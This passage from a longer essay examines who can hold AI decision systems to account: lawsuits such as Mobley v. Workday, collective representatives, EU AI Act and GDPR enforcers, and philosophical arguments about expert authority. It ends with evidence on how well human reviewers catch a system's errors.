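He sued Workday rather than the employers. Each employer had rejected him only once, and a single rejection is almost no evidence of discrimination. Workday was the only company connected to all of the rejections, and the only one whose records might show whether its software treated older or disabled applicants worse across many employers.

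Workday replied that it only supplied software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American cases, it argued that it was not an "employment agency", one of the kinds of body covered by federal discrimination law. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 she allowed this claim to proceed. Federal discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it part of the hiring, because its software rejected some applicants and recommended others. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, takes this to mean that a software company may be liable alongside an employer that lets the software do some of its hiring. On that reasoning, a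 company that sold an employer a spreadsheet would not be liable, because the employer would still sort the applicants.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which covers only the applicants who choose to join. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) notes that even applicants outside California may rely on the act, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from there. If that holds, the laws of a provider's home state could protect people across the country. Lin also let one plaintiff claim that the software used signs such as gaps in work history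 as proxies for disability. But she dismissed a racial discrimination claim by the four plaintiffs and claims that treated Workday as a direct employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026).

None of these rulings decides whether Workday discriminated against anyone. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) describes a motion to dismiss as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were true. The plaintiffs still have to prove the pattern, and Workday has withheld one obvious source of proof, its bias-testing data. In May 2026 another judge held that lawyer-client privilege protects that data, as *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains.

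Workday also maintains that its software evaluates qualifications and the employer chooses. This matters even if the company counts as an agent, because if its customers set up the software in very different ways, there may be no single practice to challenge, and the advantage of suing the provider would mostly disappear.

### Representatives whom nobody chose

A representative can pursue a case that the people it represents do not want. FNV, the union confederation in the SyRI case, also sued Uber, arguing that its drivers were employees and that the taxi industry's collective agreement should cover them. Some drivers took Uber's side because they saw themselves as independent, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026). In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to give all drivers the same status. According to Van Campenhout's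 *Dutch court rejects employee status for Uber drivers* (2026), the court said that Uber's relationship with its drivers needed to be assessed individually.

That ruling suggests that group claims work for questions with the same answer for every driver, but not for questions that depend on each driver's circumstances. A driver who sets his own hours and owns three cars may have a different employment status from one who drives sixty hours a week for Uber alone. But if the same software suspends both of them at the same customer rating without a human check, one ruling can settle whether that is lawful. The money each of them lost would still have to be assessed individually.

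Legal systems have three main ways to keep representatives accountable, and all have gaps. One is to require a mandate, as LDH had from its drivers. A mandate guarantees consent, but people can give one only if they know that something has happened to them, so the requirement works badly for hidden errors.

Another is certification, in which a court checks whether the representative is suitable before it hears the case. Dutch courts also appoint the most suitable organisation as the exclusive representative if several want to bring the same claim for damages. That could matter for Uber if the two collective actions overlap.

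Finally, the law can include everyone in a claim but let people opt out and keep their own right to sue. Opting out protects people from a representative who settles for too little, if they hear about the case in time. It cannot help someone who objects to a ruling like the one on SyRI, because the state either uses the system or it doesn't. But that person loses less than it seems, because the court decides whether the system is lawful regardless of what the representative wants, and nobody has a right to keep an unlawful system running. The serious risk is in settlements over money, where a representative can give up other people's claims in return for a payment.

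Collective complaints probably reduce the load on courts and regulators, although the other common objection is that strangers will flood the courts. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, warned in July 2026 that rising numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching them. But the 171 French drivers produced one file instead of 171, and that file led to three decisions. The SyRI claimants needed one judgment to end a system that might otherwise have led to a separate dispute over each flag. The objection is stronger where representatives can earn money from damages, since they then have a reason to sue over trivial breaches, and certification is the natural check on that.

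### Who may act under European and American law

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit body act on behalf of others if it has aims in the public interest and is active in protecting people's data rights. With a mandate from the person affected, the body can complain to a regulator or go to court, and it can claim compensation if national law allows. EU countries may also let such a body complain or sue without a mandate, but Article 80 does not extend this to compensation.

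Article 85 of the AI Act is much more open. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the authority that enforces it. The retired statistician from the benefits-office case, who had no standing before a tribunal, could therefore complain about the fraud model.

Texas, like Colorado, leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone, under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026.

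| | Who may act for others | Does the affected person have to agree? | What can they obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 80 | A non-profit body active in data protection | Yes, unless national law lets the body act alone | A regulator's decision or a court ruling; compensation only with a mandate and where national law allows |
| AI Act Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | No | The authority must take the complaint into account |
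| Colorado SB 26-189 | The attorney general | No | A lawsuit by the state, normally after sixty days to fix the violation until 2030 |

The AI Act's openness to complaints places little burden on institutions, because a complaint under Article 85 does not entitle the statistician to a ruling. By contrast, someone who complains under the GDPR can take the regulator to court if it rejects the complaint, as OQ did in the SCHUFA case. The statistician would also have little to complain about before December 2027, when the main duties for benefit systems begin to apply.

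There is a reasonable case for relying on an attorney general. Colorado's is elected, so he answers to the public in a way that a charity does not, and he can act without finding a victim willing to sue. But if he has other priorities, no one else can enforce the law. The court order that currently bars him from enforcing the Colorado Act has left it with no enforcer. A law that also let certified organisations sue would depend less on one official, though a court order against the law itself could stop them too.

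In Europe, the benefits-office claimant could authorise an organisation to complain to the data protection regulator about the duplicated wages, for her and anyone else who joined. The outcome would depend largely on the regulator. The Uber fines are unusual, since the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land.

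## What gives regulators and auditors authority over a system

Whoever complains about the duplicated wages, someone then has to examine the fraud model and decide what happens to it. The natural candidate is the person who understands it best. Set out in steps, the case for her is:

1. Some questions about a system have correct answers, such as whether it counts certain wages twice.
2. Some people find those answers more reliably than others.
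3. Whoever finds them most reliably should have the power to decide what happens to the system.
4. So expert auditors should have that power.

This argument also appears in a much older debate in political philosophy about whether the wise should govern. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, David Estlund divides the argument into claims about truth, knowledge and authority. He accepts the first two, that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know more of them, but rejects the third, that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule.

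### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring authority from expertise, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient has good reason to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, a data scientist who correctly finds that the fraud model duplicates wages has no right to log into the benefits office's server and switch the model off.

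Estlund argues that knowing best does not entitle someone to rule, because the people who would have to obey might not accept that she knows best. If one religion were true, its followers would be the experts on many questions, but they would still not be entitled to rule people who sincerely doubt it. He requires a justification to be acceptable from every point of view, including mistaken ones, except those of people who are vicious or simply want to dominate others. He makes this exception because almost nothing would be justified if everyone had to agree.

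In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair reply to the view that a headcount is enough, but Estlund doesn't hold that view. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong, because trials follow a procedure that tends to reach the right result and that reasonable people can accept. A vigilante who correctly identifies the criminal lacks the backing of such a procedure.

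His objection is weaker against an auditor who makes a narrow technical finding. Once someone has compared the payslips with the model's records, nobody can reasonably dispute that July's wages appear twice. But an auditor with authority over the system would also have to decide whether the office may keep using it, which is a different kind of question.

Suppose that at the current threshold of 80 the office suspends 500 claimants a month, of whom 150 are honest. At a threshold of 95 it would suspend 120, of whom 10 are honest. Raising the threshold would spare 140 honest people and miss 240 more fraudulent claims. A good auditor can establish these numbers, but her training does not equip her to judge whether sparing the 140 people is worth missing the 240 claims.

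An example in *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) helps separate the two questions. A plane passenger has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger how to do it. The second passenger ought to follow his orders because she already has a duty to save the man, and this is the best way to do it. The doctor need not be an expert on whether she has that duty. An auditor who explains how to stop the model from duplicating wages is in the doctor's position. If she orders the office to stop suspending people at 80, she is also deciding how to balance the interests of honest claimants against the cost of fraud.

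Viehoff also distinguishes a duty to obey someone because she is an expert from a reason to appoint experts to positions whose authority comes from somewhere else. A less capable candidate who is appointed by mistake still has the powers of the position. The retired statistician may understand fraud models far better than the government inspector, but the office still has to obey the inspector. Expertise seems to belong in the choice of whom to appoint, and the AI Act puts it there too by requiring national regulators to employ staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data and fundamental rights.

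### When an institution does better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains how an expert can have authority even if nobody appointed her. His "service conception" justifies authority by what it does for the people under it. Kirby (2017) sets out its three conditions in *The Service Conception*. Following the authority must lead people to act more in line with the reasons they already have than deciding for themselves would. Getting the matter right must be more important than making one's own choice. And the authority must base its directives on the reasons those people already have. Someone who accepts such an authority treats its order as settling the matter, not as one more consideration to weigh.

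The benefits office already has strong reasons to pay people what they are owed and not to discriminate. If an auditor is much better than the office at judging whether its model does this, then on Raz's view the office may have a duty to follow her directions, even though no statute mentions her. This is plausible, since a manager who ignored a well-founded warning only because it came from outside would be acting badly. But the duty would not give the auditor a right to enter the building or a way to make an unwilling office comply.

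The office must also be able to tell which auditors are competent. Raz wrote that authorities "must be knowable" to the people under them. Building on this, Viehoff argues that following an expert helps only if people are better at identifying the expert than at answering the original question, and by enough to make up for the expert's own mistakes.

Some invented figures show how demanding this is. Suppose the office, left to itself, judges correctly in 70 cases out of 100 whether a model is fit to use. Good auditors are right in 90 and poor ones in 50. If half the auditors on the market are poor and the office cannot tell which, it will get the right answer in

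0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 cases,

which is no improvement at all. If a public body vets auditors so that nine in ten are good, the figure rises to

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 cases.

Vetting therefore adds a good deal even if auditors learn nothing from it. It also makes the auditor a weaker counterexample to Estlund, because she now has some public endorsement.

A provider that doesn't want an audit might sincerely believe that the auditor is incompetent. Kirby finds that Raz's writings support both answers to whether the people under an authority must actually believe it is legitimate. If they must, a stubborn provider can escape the auditor's authority by doubting her. Viehoff's version avoids this because it requires only that the provider *could* reliably identify her as an expert. But someone still has to decide whether the provider's doubts are reasonable, preferably someone other than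 the provider.

The approach is even weaker when applied to a whole industry. Thirty lenders might each have good reason to follow a different auditor, and one auditor might accept a false-alarm rate that another would reject. Viehoff argues that political authority requires most people to have reason to obey the *same* expert, which is unlikely where they disagree about values. Expertise alone is therefore not enough to give a regulator the authority to set one limit for every lender.

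### The case for a public mandate

Lazar's chapter *Automatic Authorities* (2024) examines the power that institutions exercise through automated systems from the perspective of the people affected. He asks what this power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another.

Lazar's main example of the "who" question is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could alert people who had been near an infected person, but to work properly on most phones they needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made a decision that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic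 countries.

If an expert auditor without a legal mandate had the final say, she would be in the same position as the companies. By approving the threshold of 80, she would in effect accept that 150 honest people a month lose their payments, and neither they nor anyone who represents them gave her that power. In Lazar's view, she can advise the office and publish her findings, but she has no right to decide. The need for a mandate grows with the importance of the institution, so an auditor of a music app's recommendations would have much less need for one.

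Real mandates are very weak, since no claimant voted for the inspector and hardly any voter has heard of the threshold. Still, a statutory regulator answers to a legislature that can change its powers and to courts that can overturn its decisions. A claimant has no comparable way to hold an auditor to account when the auditor works under a private contract. A more serious difficulty is that a majority might be happy for 150 honest claimants to lose their money if it reduced fraud, and a mandate does not make that fair. Lazar's "how" question is meant to deal with such cases, since it requires the institution to treat people consistently, give them reasons and let them contest the result.

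Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats whether the public will accept a system's power as separate from whether the system performs well. He discusses the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on removing posts and which issues reasoned opinions much as a court does. In his view, these opinions can improve how Meta moderates speech but do not explain why Meta should have so much power over speech. Because people may accept a body that has no right to rule or reject one that does, his argument about what they believe is better evidence that private oversight will meet resistance than that such oversight is wrong.

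### A test with four parts

These arguments suggest checking whether a body that claims authority over an AI decision system has a legal mandate, independence from the party it audits, access to the system, and the power to make binding decisions.

The mandate answers Estlund's question about what makes someone boss, and it means people don't have to argue about which expert to follow. The need for independence follows from Raz's requirement that an authority act on the reasons that apply to the people under it. An auditor who needs the office to renew her contract has a reason of her own to approve the model, and the office gains nothing from obeying a judgment distorted by that interest.

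Regulators and auditors need access to a system because general expertise doesn't tell them how that particular system works. Even an excellent statistician cannot find the duplicated wages by reading a sales brochure. Access also matters to the public. In a draft paper that MINT Lab's *New Draft* describes, Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those with power over them use it legitimately. Most people will never read a model's documentation, so they depend on someone who can read it and report what they find.

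Regulators and auditors have authority over a system, rather than an advisory role, when their decisions are binding. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body that studies administrative procedure, warns that a focus on transparency may come at the expense of accountability, which also requires that the public can affect policy. An auditor who may publish a damning report but cannot make anyone act on it provides only transparency.

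Competence is not on the list because it is a reason to appoint someone, not a source of power. A legislature can give all four things to an agency that is bad at its job. It can also fail to say what the agency should measure. Karanicolas notes that American policies on government AI lack working definitions of words like "fair" and "safe". Without a definition of "fair", an inspector who orders the office to make its model "fair" is probably enforcing her own view of the 140 honest claimants and the 240 frauds.

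The Dutch data protection regulator that fined Uber meets all four parts of the test. It acts under a statute, does not depend on Uber for money, can demand records and can impose penalties. Many newer bodies that oversee AI fail at least one part of the test.

### Who enforces the AI Act

Much of the AI Act's enforcement system comes from European product-safety law. Each EU country must designate at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that checks whether toys and machines on sale are safe. The authority is normally the financial supervisor for AI that banks use in lending, and usually the data protection regulator for police and border uses.

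These authorities have strong formal powers. They can see a provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test a high-risk system. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods of testing have proved insufficient. They can order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, and can restrict its use themselves if the company does nothing. Most breaches by companies carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so the city benefits office might face an order but no fine.

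The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It can request documents, evaluate a model and require changes. The benefits office's model only scores claimants for fraud, so a national authority would normally supervise it. If a clerk also used a chatbot to summarise files, the AI Office could examine the model behind the chatbot, but it could not restore anyone's housing support.

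Article 77 gives a role to national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they can obtain the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need them for their own work. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Suppose an equality body suspects that the fraud model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. Article 77 would help it find out, but any power to act on the answer would have to come from the equality body's own statute. (Anyone planning to use Article 77 should check the amended text, because the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have sent these requests through the market surveillance authority.)

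The 2026 amendments have left much of this structure with little to enforce. Legal 500 gives the current dates:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, duties on AI literacy and general-purpose models, transparency rules | Already in force |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
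| Main duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI covered by existing product laws | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, an authority that investigates the fraud model will have a mandate, but almost none of the rules it was created to enforce will apply yet. Article 77 is also less useful for now, because it gives access to documents that the Act requires, and providers of these systems do not yet have to write most of them. An equality body that wants to investigate in the meantime will have to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR.

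Even after that date, most providers will check their own systems before selling them. The Act requires no outside auditor for hiring, credit or benefits systems. Some biometric systems need approval from an independent certifier, called a notified body, but the provider generally chooses it and pays its fees. A public authority will usually see a system only after it is in use.

The product-safety approach also has a gap for the people such systems judge. Karanicolas observes that regulation based on assessing risks works better against predictable harms across a whole system than against harms to individuals. A market surveillance authority could make the provider fix the duplication for every claimant with two employers, but it would not decide whether this claimant should get back the money she lost in March. (The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people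 can oversee them, under Article 14, but that concerns staff who use the system and not outside regulators.)

### Auditors whom companies choose

Two California bills would have organised private auditing of AI. The spring 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct.

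A register like the one in AB 1405 could help deployers tell good auditors from poor ones, if the state does more than collect names and fees. It could then move a deployer from the hypothetical market where half the auditors are poor towards the one where nine in ten are good. An auditor would still need a contract, or another law that requires an audit, to get access to a system or power over it.

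SB 813 gave certifiers more influence, because a developer without a certificate would lose the legal protection. But the developer could still sell its model, and it could choose its certifier. A certifier with ten clients that each pay $300,000 a year would lose a tenth of its income if it failed one and that client moved to a more lenient competitor, and the other nine would probably notice. The attorney general could withdraw the licence of a certifier that became too lenient, but a certificate granted too leniently looks the same as a deserved one until something goes wrong.

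The obvious remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so that the auditor doesn't risk losing business by reporting problems. However, the regulator may assign someone who knows little about the particular technology, and the company may well make a better-informed choice. For a fraud model whose output determines whether people can pay their rent, independence seems worth some loss of specialist knowledge.

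The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that signed could refuse an auditor access, or ignore her findings, without breaking any law. It might still cooperate, since a public refusal would be embarrassing and could invite legislation, but that incentive gives the auditor no authority.

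The accord's auditors would also examine the wrong thing for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because they would look at a developer's controls over its own technology. SB 813 likewise concerned the model and the harm it might cause, and a certificate would not have covered every later use. Even if a developer had excellent safeguards against the theft or misuse of its model, a benefits office could still use the model with a badly chosen threshold and suspend honest claimants. To find that mistake, an auditor has to examine the deployer's decisions, including how many suspended claimants turned out to be honest.

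| Body | Legal mandate | Independence | Access | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert whom nobody appointed | None | Possibly | Whatever the company allows | None |
| Market surveillance authority (AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Documents and data; source code in limited cases | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| AI Office (AI Act) | Yes, mainly for general-purpose models | Yes | Documents and the model | Yes |
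| Article 77 body (AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Documents; can ask for a test | Only under its own statute |
| Private certifier (SB 813, spring 2025 version) | A state licence | Doubtful, since the developer chooses | By agreement with the developer | Can refuse a certificate |
| External auditor (White House accord) | None | Depends on who appoints and pays | By agreement with the company | None |

The certifier and the accord's auditor can still do useful work despite their weak entries. A company may learn about a fault from a private audit years before any regulator would have found it. But such an audit does not replace a public body, and passing one does not mean a company has answered to the people its systems affect.

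### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado's attorney general seems to meet the test easily, since he has a statutory mandate, is independent of the companies, and can investigate and sue them. But a court order issued after a federal challenge to the state's law currently bars him from using these powers.

According to Legal 500, Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, told the US Department of Justice to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. In April 2026 the department intervened in a federal lawsuit against Colorado's original AI law. On 27 April the court issued an order that stops the state's attorney general from starting any enforcement, including investigations, under the original law or its 2026 replacement. The order covered the replacement before the governor signed it in May.

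The parties agreed to the order, and the judge has not ruled that the law is invalid or that Colorado lacked the power to pass it. The restriction covers violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The plaintiff must make that request by 17 December 2026, 28 days after Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November.

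The plaintiff had not yet requested the injunction when Legal 500 described the case on 10 November. Even if the plaintiff files on the last permitted day, the court would have only two weeks to rule before the new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a period without enforcement is very likely. The attorney general may also never be able to act on violations from that period. Suppose a company ignores a rejected applicant's request for review in January and the court refuses the injunction on 1 March. The order covers violations up to 15 March, so on its terms the attorney general could not bring a case over the January violation, even after defeating the injunction request.

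The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has argued in a proposed policy statement that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI outputs may conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal in mid-October. A policy statement would explain to companies how the commission reads the law, but courts would decide whether that reading is right.

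The philosophical accounts of authority do not settle this dispute. On Raz's view, authority depends on whose directions help companies treat applicants as they should, which might favor Colorado for hiring and the federal government for something else. Lazar's view looks more promising for Colorado, because its legislature represents the people in the state whom these systems refuse jobs and loans. But Coloradans also vote for president and Congress, and a provider in Denver may sell the same software in all fifty states. The principle that authority should come from the people affected does not determine which government should prevail when both represent them. In the United States, the courts decide that under the Constitution.

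The order limits enforcement but leaves the statute in place, so a company that operates in Colorado still has to obey the Act from January. Until the order lapses, a rejected applicant will depend on the company, and on the employee it assigns to her file, for a real reconsideration.

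## The human reviewer inside the institution

The employee who reopens a rejected application is a human reviewer, like the clerk in the benefits office. The usual argument for having reviewers is short:

1. Every AI decision system gets some cases wrong.
2. A person who looks at each case will recognise many of the wrong decisions and change them.
3. So a system with a reviewer makes fewer wrong decisions than the system alone.

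AI decision systems do make errors, but whether reviewers recognise them depends on how people behave at work, and much of the evidence on that is discouraging. A reviewer who can change wrong decisions can also change right ones, which the argument leaves out.

### A reviewer with real authority

A reviewer has real authority if she can find out that a decision is wrong and the institution will act on what she finds. Her job title does not guarantee either condition. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection law within the EU's institutions, questions common assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that human operators "possess the authority to decide".

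California has turned the idea into a legal definition. Its privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note, gives 1 January 2027 as the date by which businesses must comply, and that includes businesses already using such technology. "Human involvement" in a decision requires a reviewer who meets three conditions. She must:

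- know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These rules would not bind a city benefits office, but they are a good standard for judging its clerk's review. She has the power to refuse a suspension, because office policy requires her approval. She knows that the threshold is 80, but she can hardly interpret a score of 91 if nobody has told her how many people with that score turn out to be honest. She looked only at the screen. She has 41 files to review in a four-hour morning, which leaves less than six minutes for each, not long enough to obtain a payslip and compare it with the payroll record.

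The AI Act divides similar requirements between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article applies to benefits systems until December 2027.

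The word "support" may turn out to matter most. An office can give a clerk formal authority by adding a sentence to her job description, but it would struggle to argue that six minutes per file is adequate support. However, neither law sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects a reviewer whose manager gives her a poor rating for disagreeing with the system too often.

### Reviewers who take a system outside the rules

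In California, the same definition determines whether the rules apply. They cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The regulation, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), defines this as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. An employer whose reviewer meets all three conditions therefore does not have to comply with the rules, as National Law Review explains. A covered employer must notify applicants before it uses the system, generally let them opt out, and explain on request how the system reached its output. The definition in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitated a person's decision.

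A job applicant loses the right to an explanation under these rules when the employer provides a reviewer. This is fair only if the reviewer protects her at least as well as the explanation would have. She also cannot easily check whether the reviewer qualifies, because an employer that considers itself exempt will not send her a notice. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same weakness.

Canada's federal government took a different approach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before a department puts a system into production, it must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. It must then meet the requirements that an appendix sets for that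 level of impact. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two of the four levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects of a decision are difficult or impossible to reverse.

Under the Canadian directive, adding a human reviewer does not exempt a department from any requirements, so it has no reason to appoint one for show. This seems the better design because the affected person keeps her other safeguards even if the reviewer is useless, and a good reviewer gives her an extra one.

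### Corroboration before dismissal

California adopted a stricter rule for dismissals on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. Public employers, including cities, must also comply.

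This is a rule of admissibility. The reviewer has to decide only whether the output is good enough to count as evidence, not whether the employee should lose her job. The employer can still dismiss her for reasons it can establish with other evidence.

A reviewer may corroborate an output with other evidence, such as witness interviews or personnel files, but the text is weak because it also lets her use the data behind the output. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for fourteen late arrivals because the clock in the badge reader runs ten minutes fast. The badge records will also show fourteen late arrivals. The reviewer would discover the fault only if she asked the supervisor or checked another record, which the text does not require.

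National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the act does not define "primarily relies". The burden of proof partly makes up for this. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make such a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. (The drafting is careless here. The clause on the burden of proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern discipline and termination, and an employer's lawyer may well try to exploit the difference.)

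The employee must receive a notice that the employer primarily relied on a system and that a person corroborated its output. She can then ask for a description of her data. According to National Law Review, the act gives her no separate right to sue, although employees may try to use an existing California law that lets them enforce the labour code. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

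Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, calling its restrictions "overly broad" and wanting to see first how well the privacy regulations worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The version that passed does not protect drivers who work for an app as independent contractors.

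### How reviewers behave

All these rules assume that reviewers with the right powers will use them well. Ben Green questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from the research of the time that people were mostly unable to do what the policies required. He also thought the policies made faulty systems look acceptable.

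Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have since run a much larger test, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They then used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as inputs, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both inputs.

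In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 chose on their own, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would have followed it in 50 per cent. They were just as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. This is awkward for Article 14, which relies partly on making reviewers aware of a system's limits. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always taking the advice, and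 those who received it earned no more than those who did not. (The researchers had no separate data on which to test the models, so the models might do worse with new applicants.)

The advice still affected who was chosen. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair models removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans, and with the generic models the professionals discriminated against women instead. Overrides also partly reflected the professionals' own preferences, as Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced people who received advice no more than people who chose alone, so the software does not seem to have increased their effect. But an employer that buys a fair model and lets its staff override it freely may bring back some of the bias the model was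 meant to remove.

The experiment has limits. The professionals were choosing strangers for a few euros, and nobody's career depended on the result. They also saw only the facts that the generic models used, so they could not use the "other relevant information" that California requires a reviewer to consider. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) also reports interviews with 13 of the professionals, who thought they were better than a model at judging individual circumstances. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

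Participants in another experiment followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with a neutral AI, but when the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The task differed too much from the European one for a direct comparison. Still, the two experiments suggest that an institution cannot assume its reviewers will err in a particular direction, because some will accept bad advice and others will reject good advice.

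The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the staff who screened calls there. A technical fault had caused the software to show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

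These workers had the score, the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain why they did better. Explaining the software alone seems to help less. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. One hotline is not enough to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a reviewer catches more errors when she has information the system lacks.

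### When overrides help

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make a system worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides 60. In 24 of these cases the system was wrong, so she fixes an error. In the other 36 the system was right, so she creates one. The total is now

100 − 24 + 36 = 112 errors,

which is 12 more than the system would have made without her.

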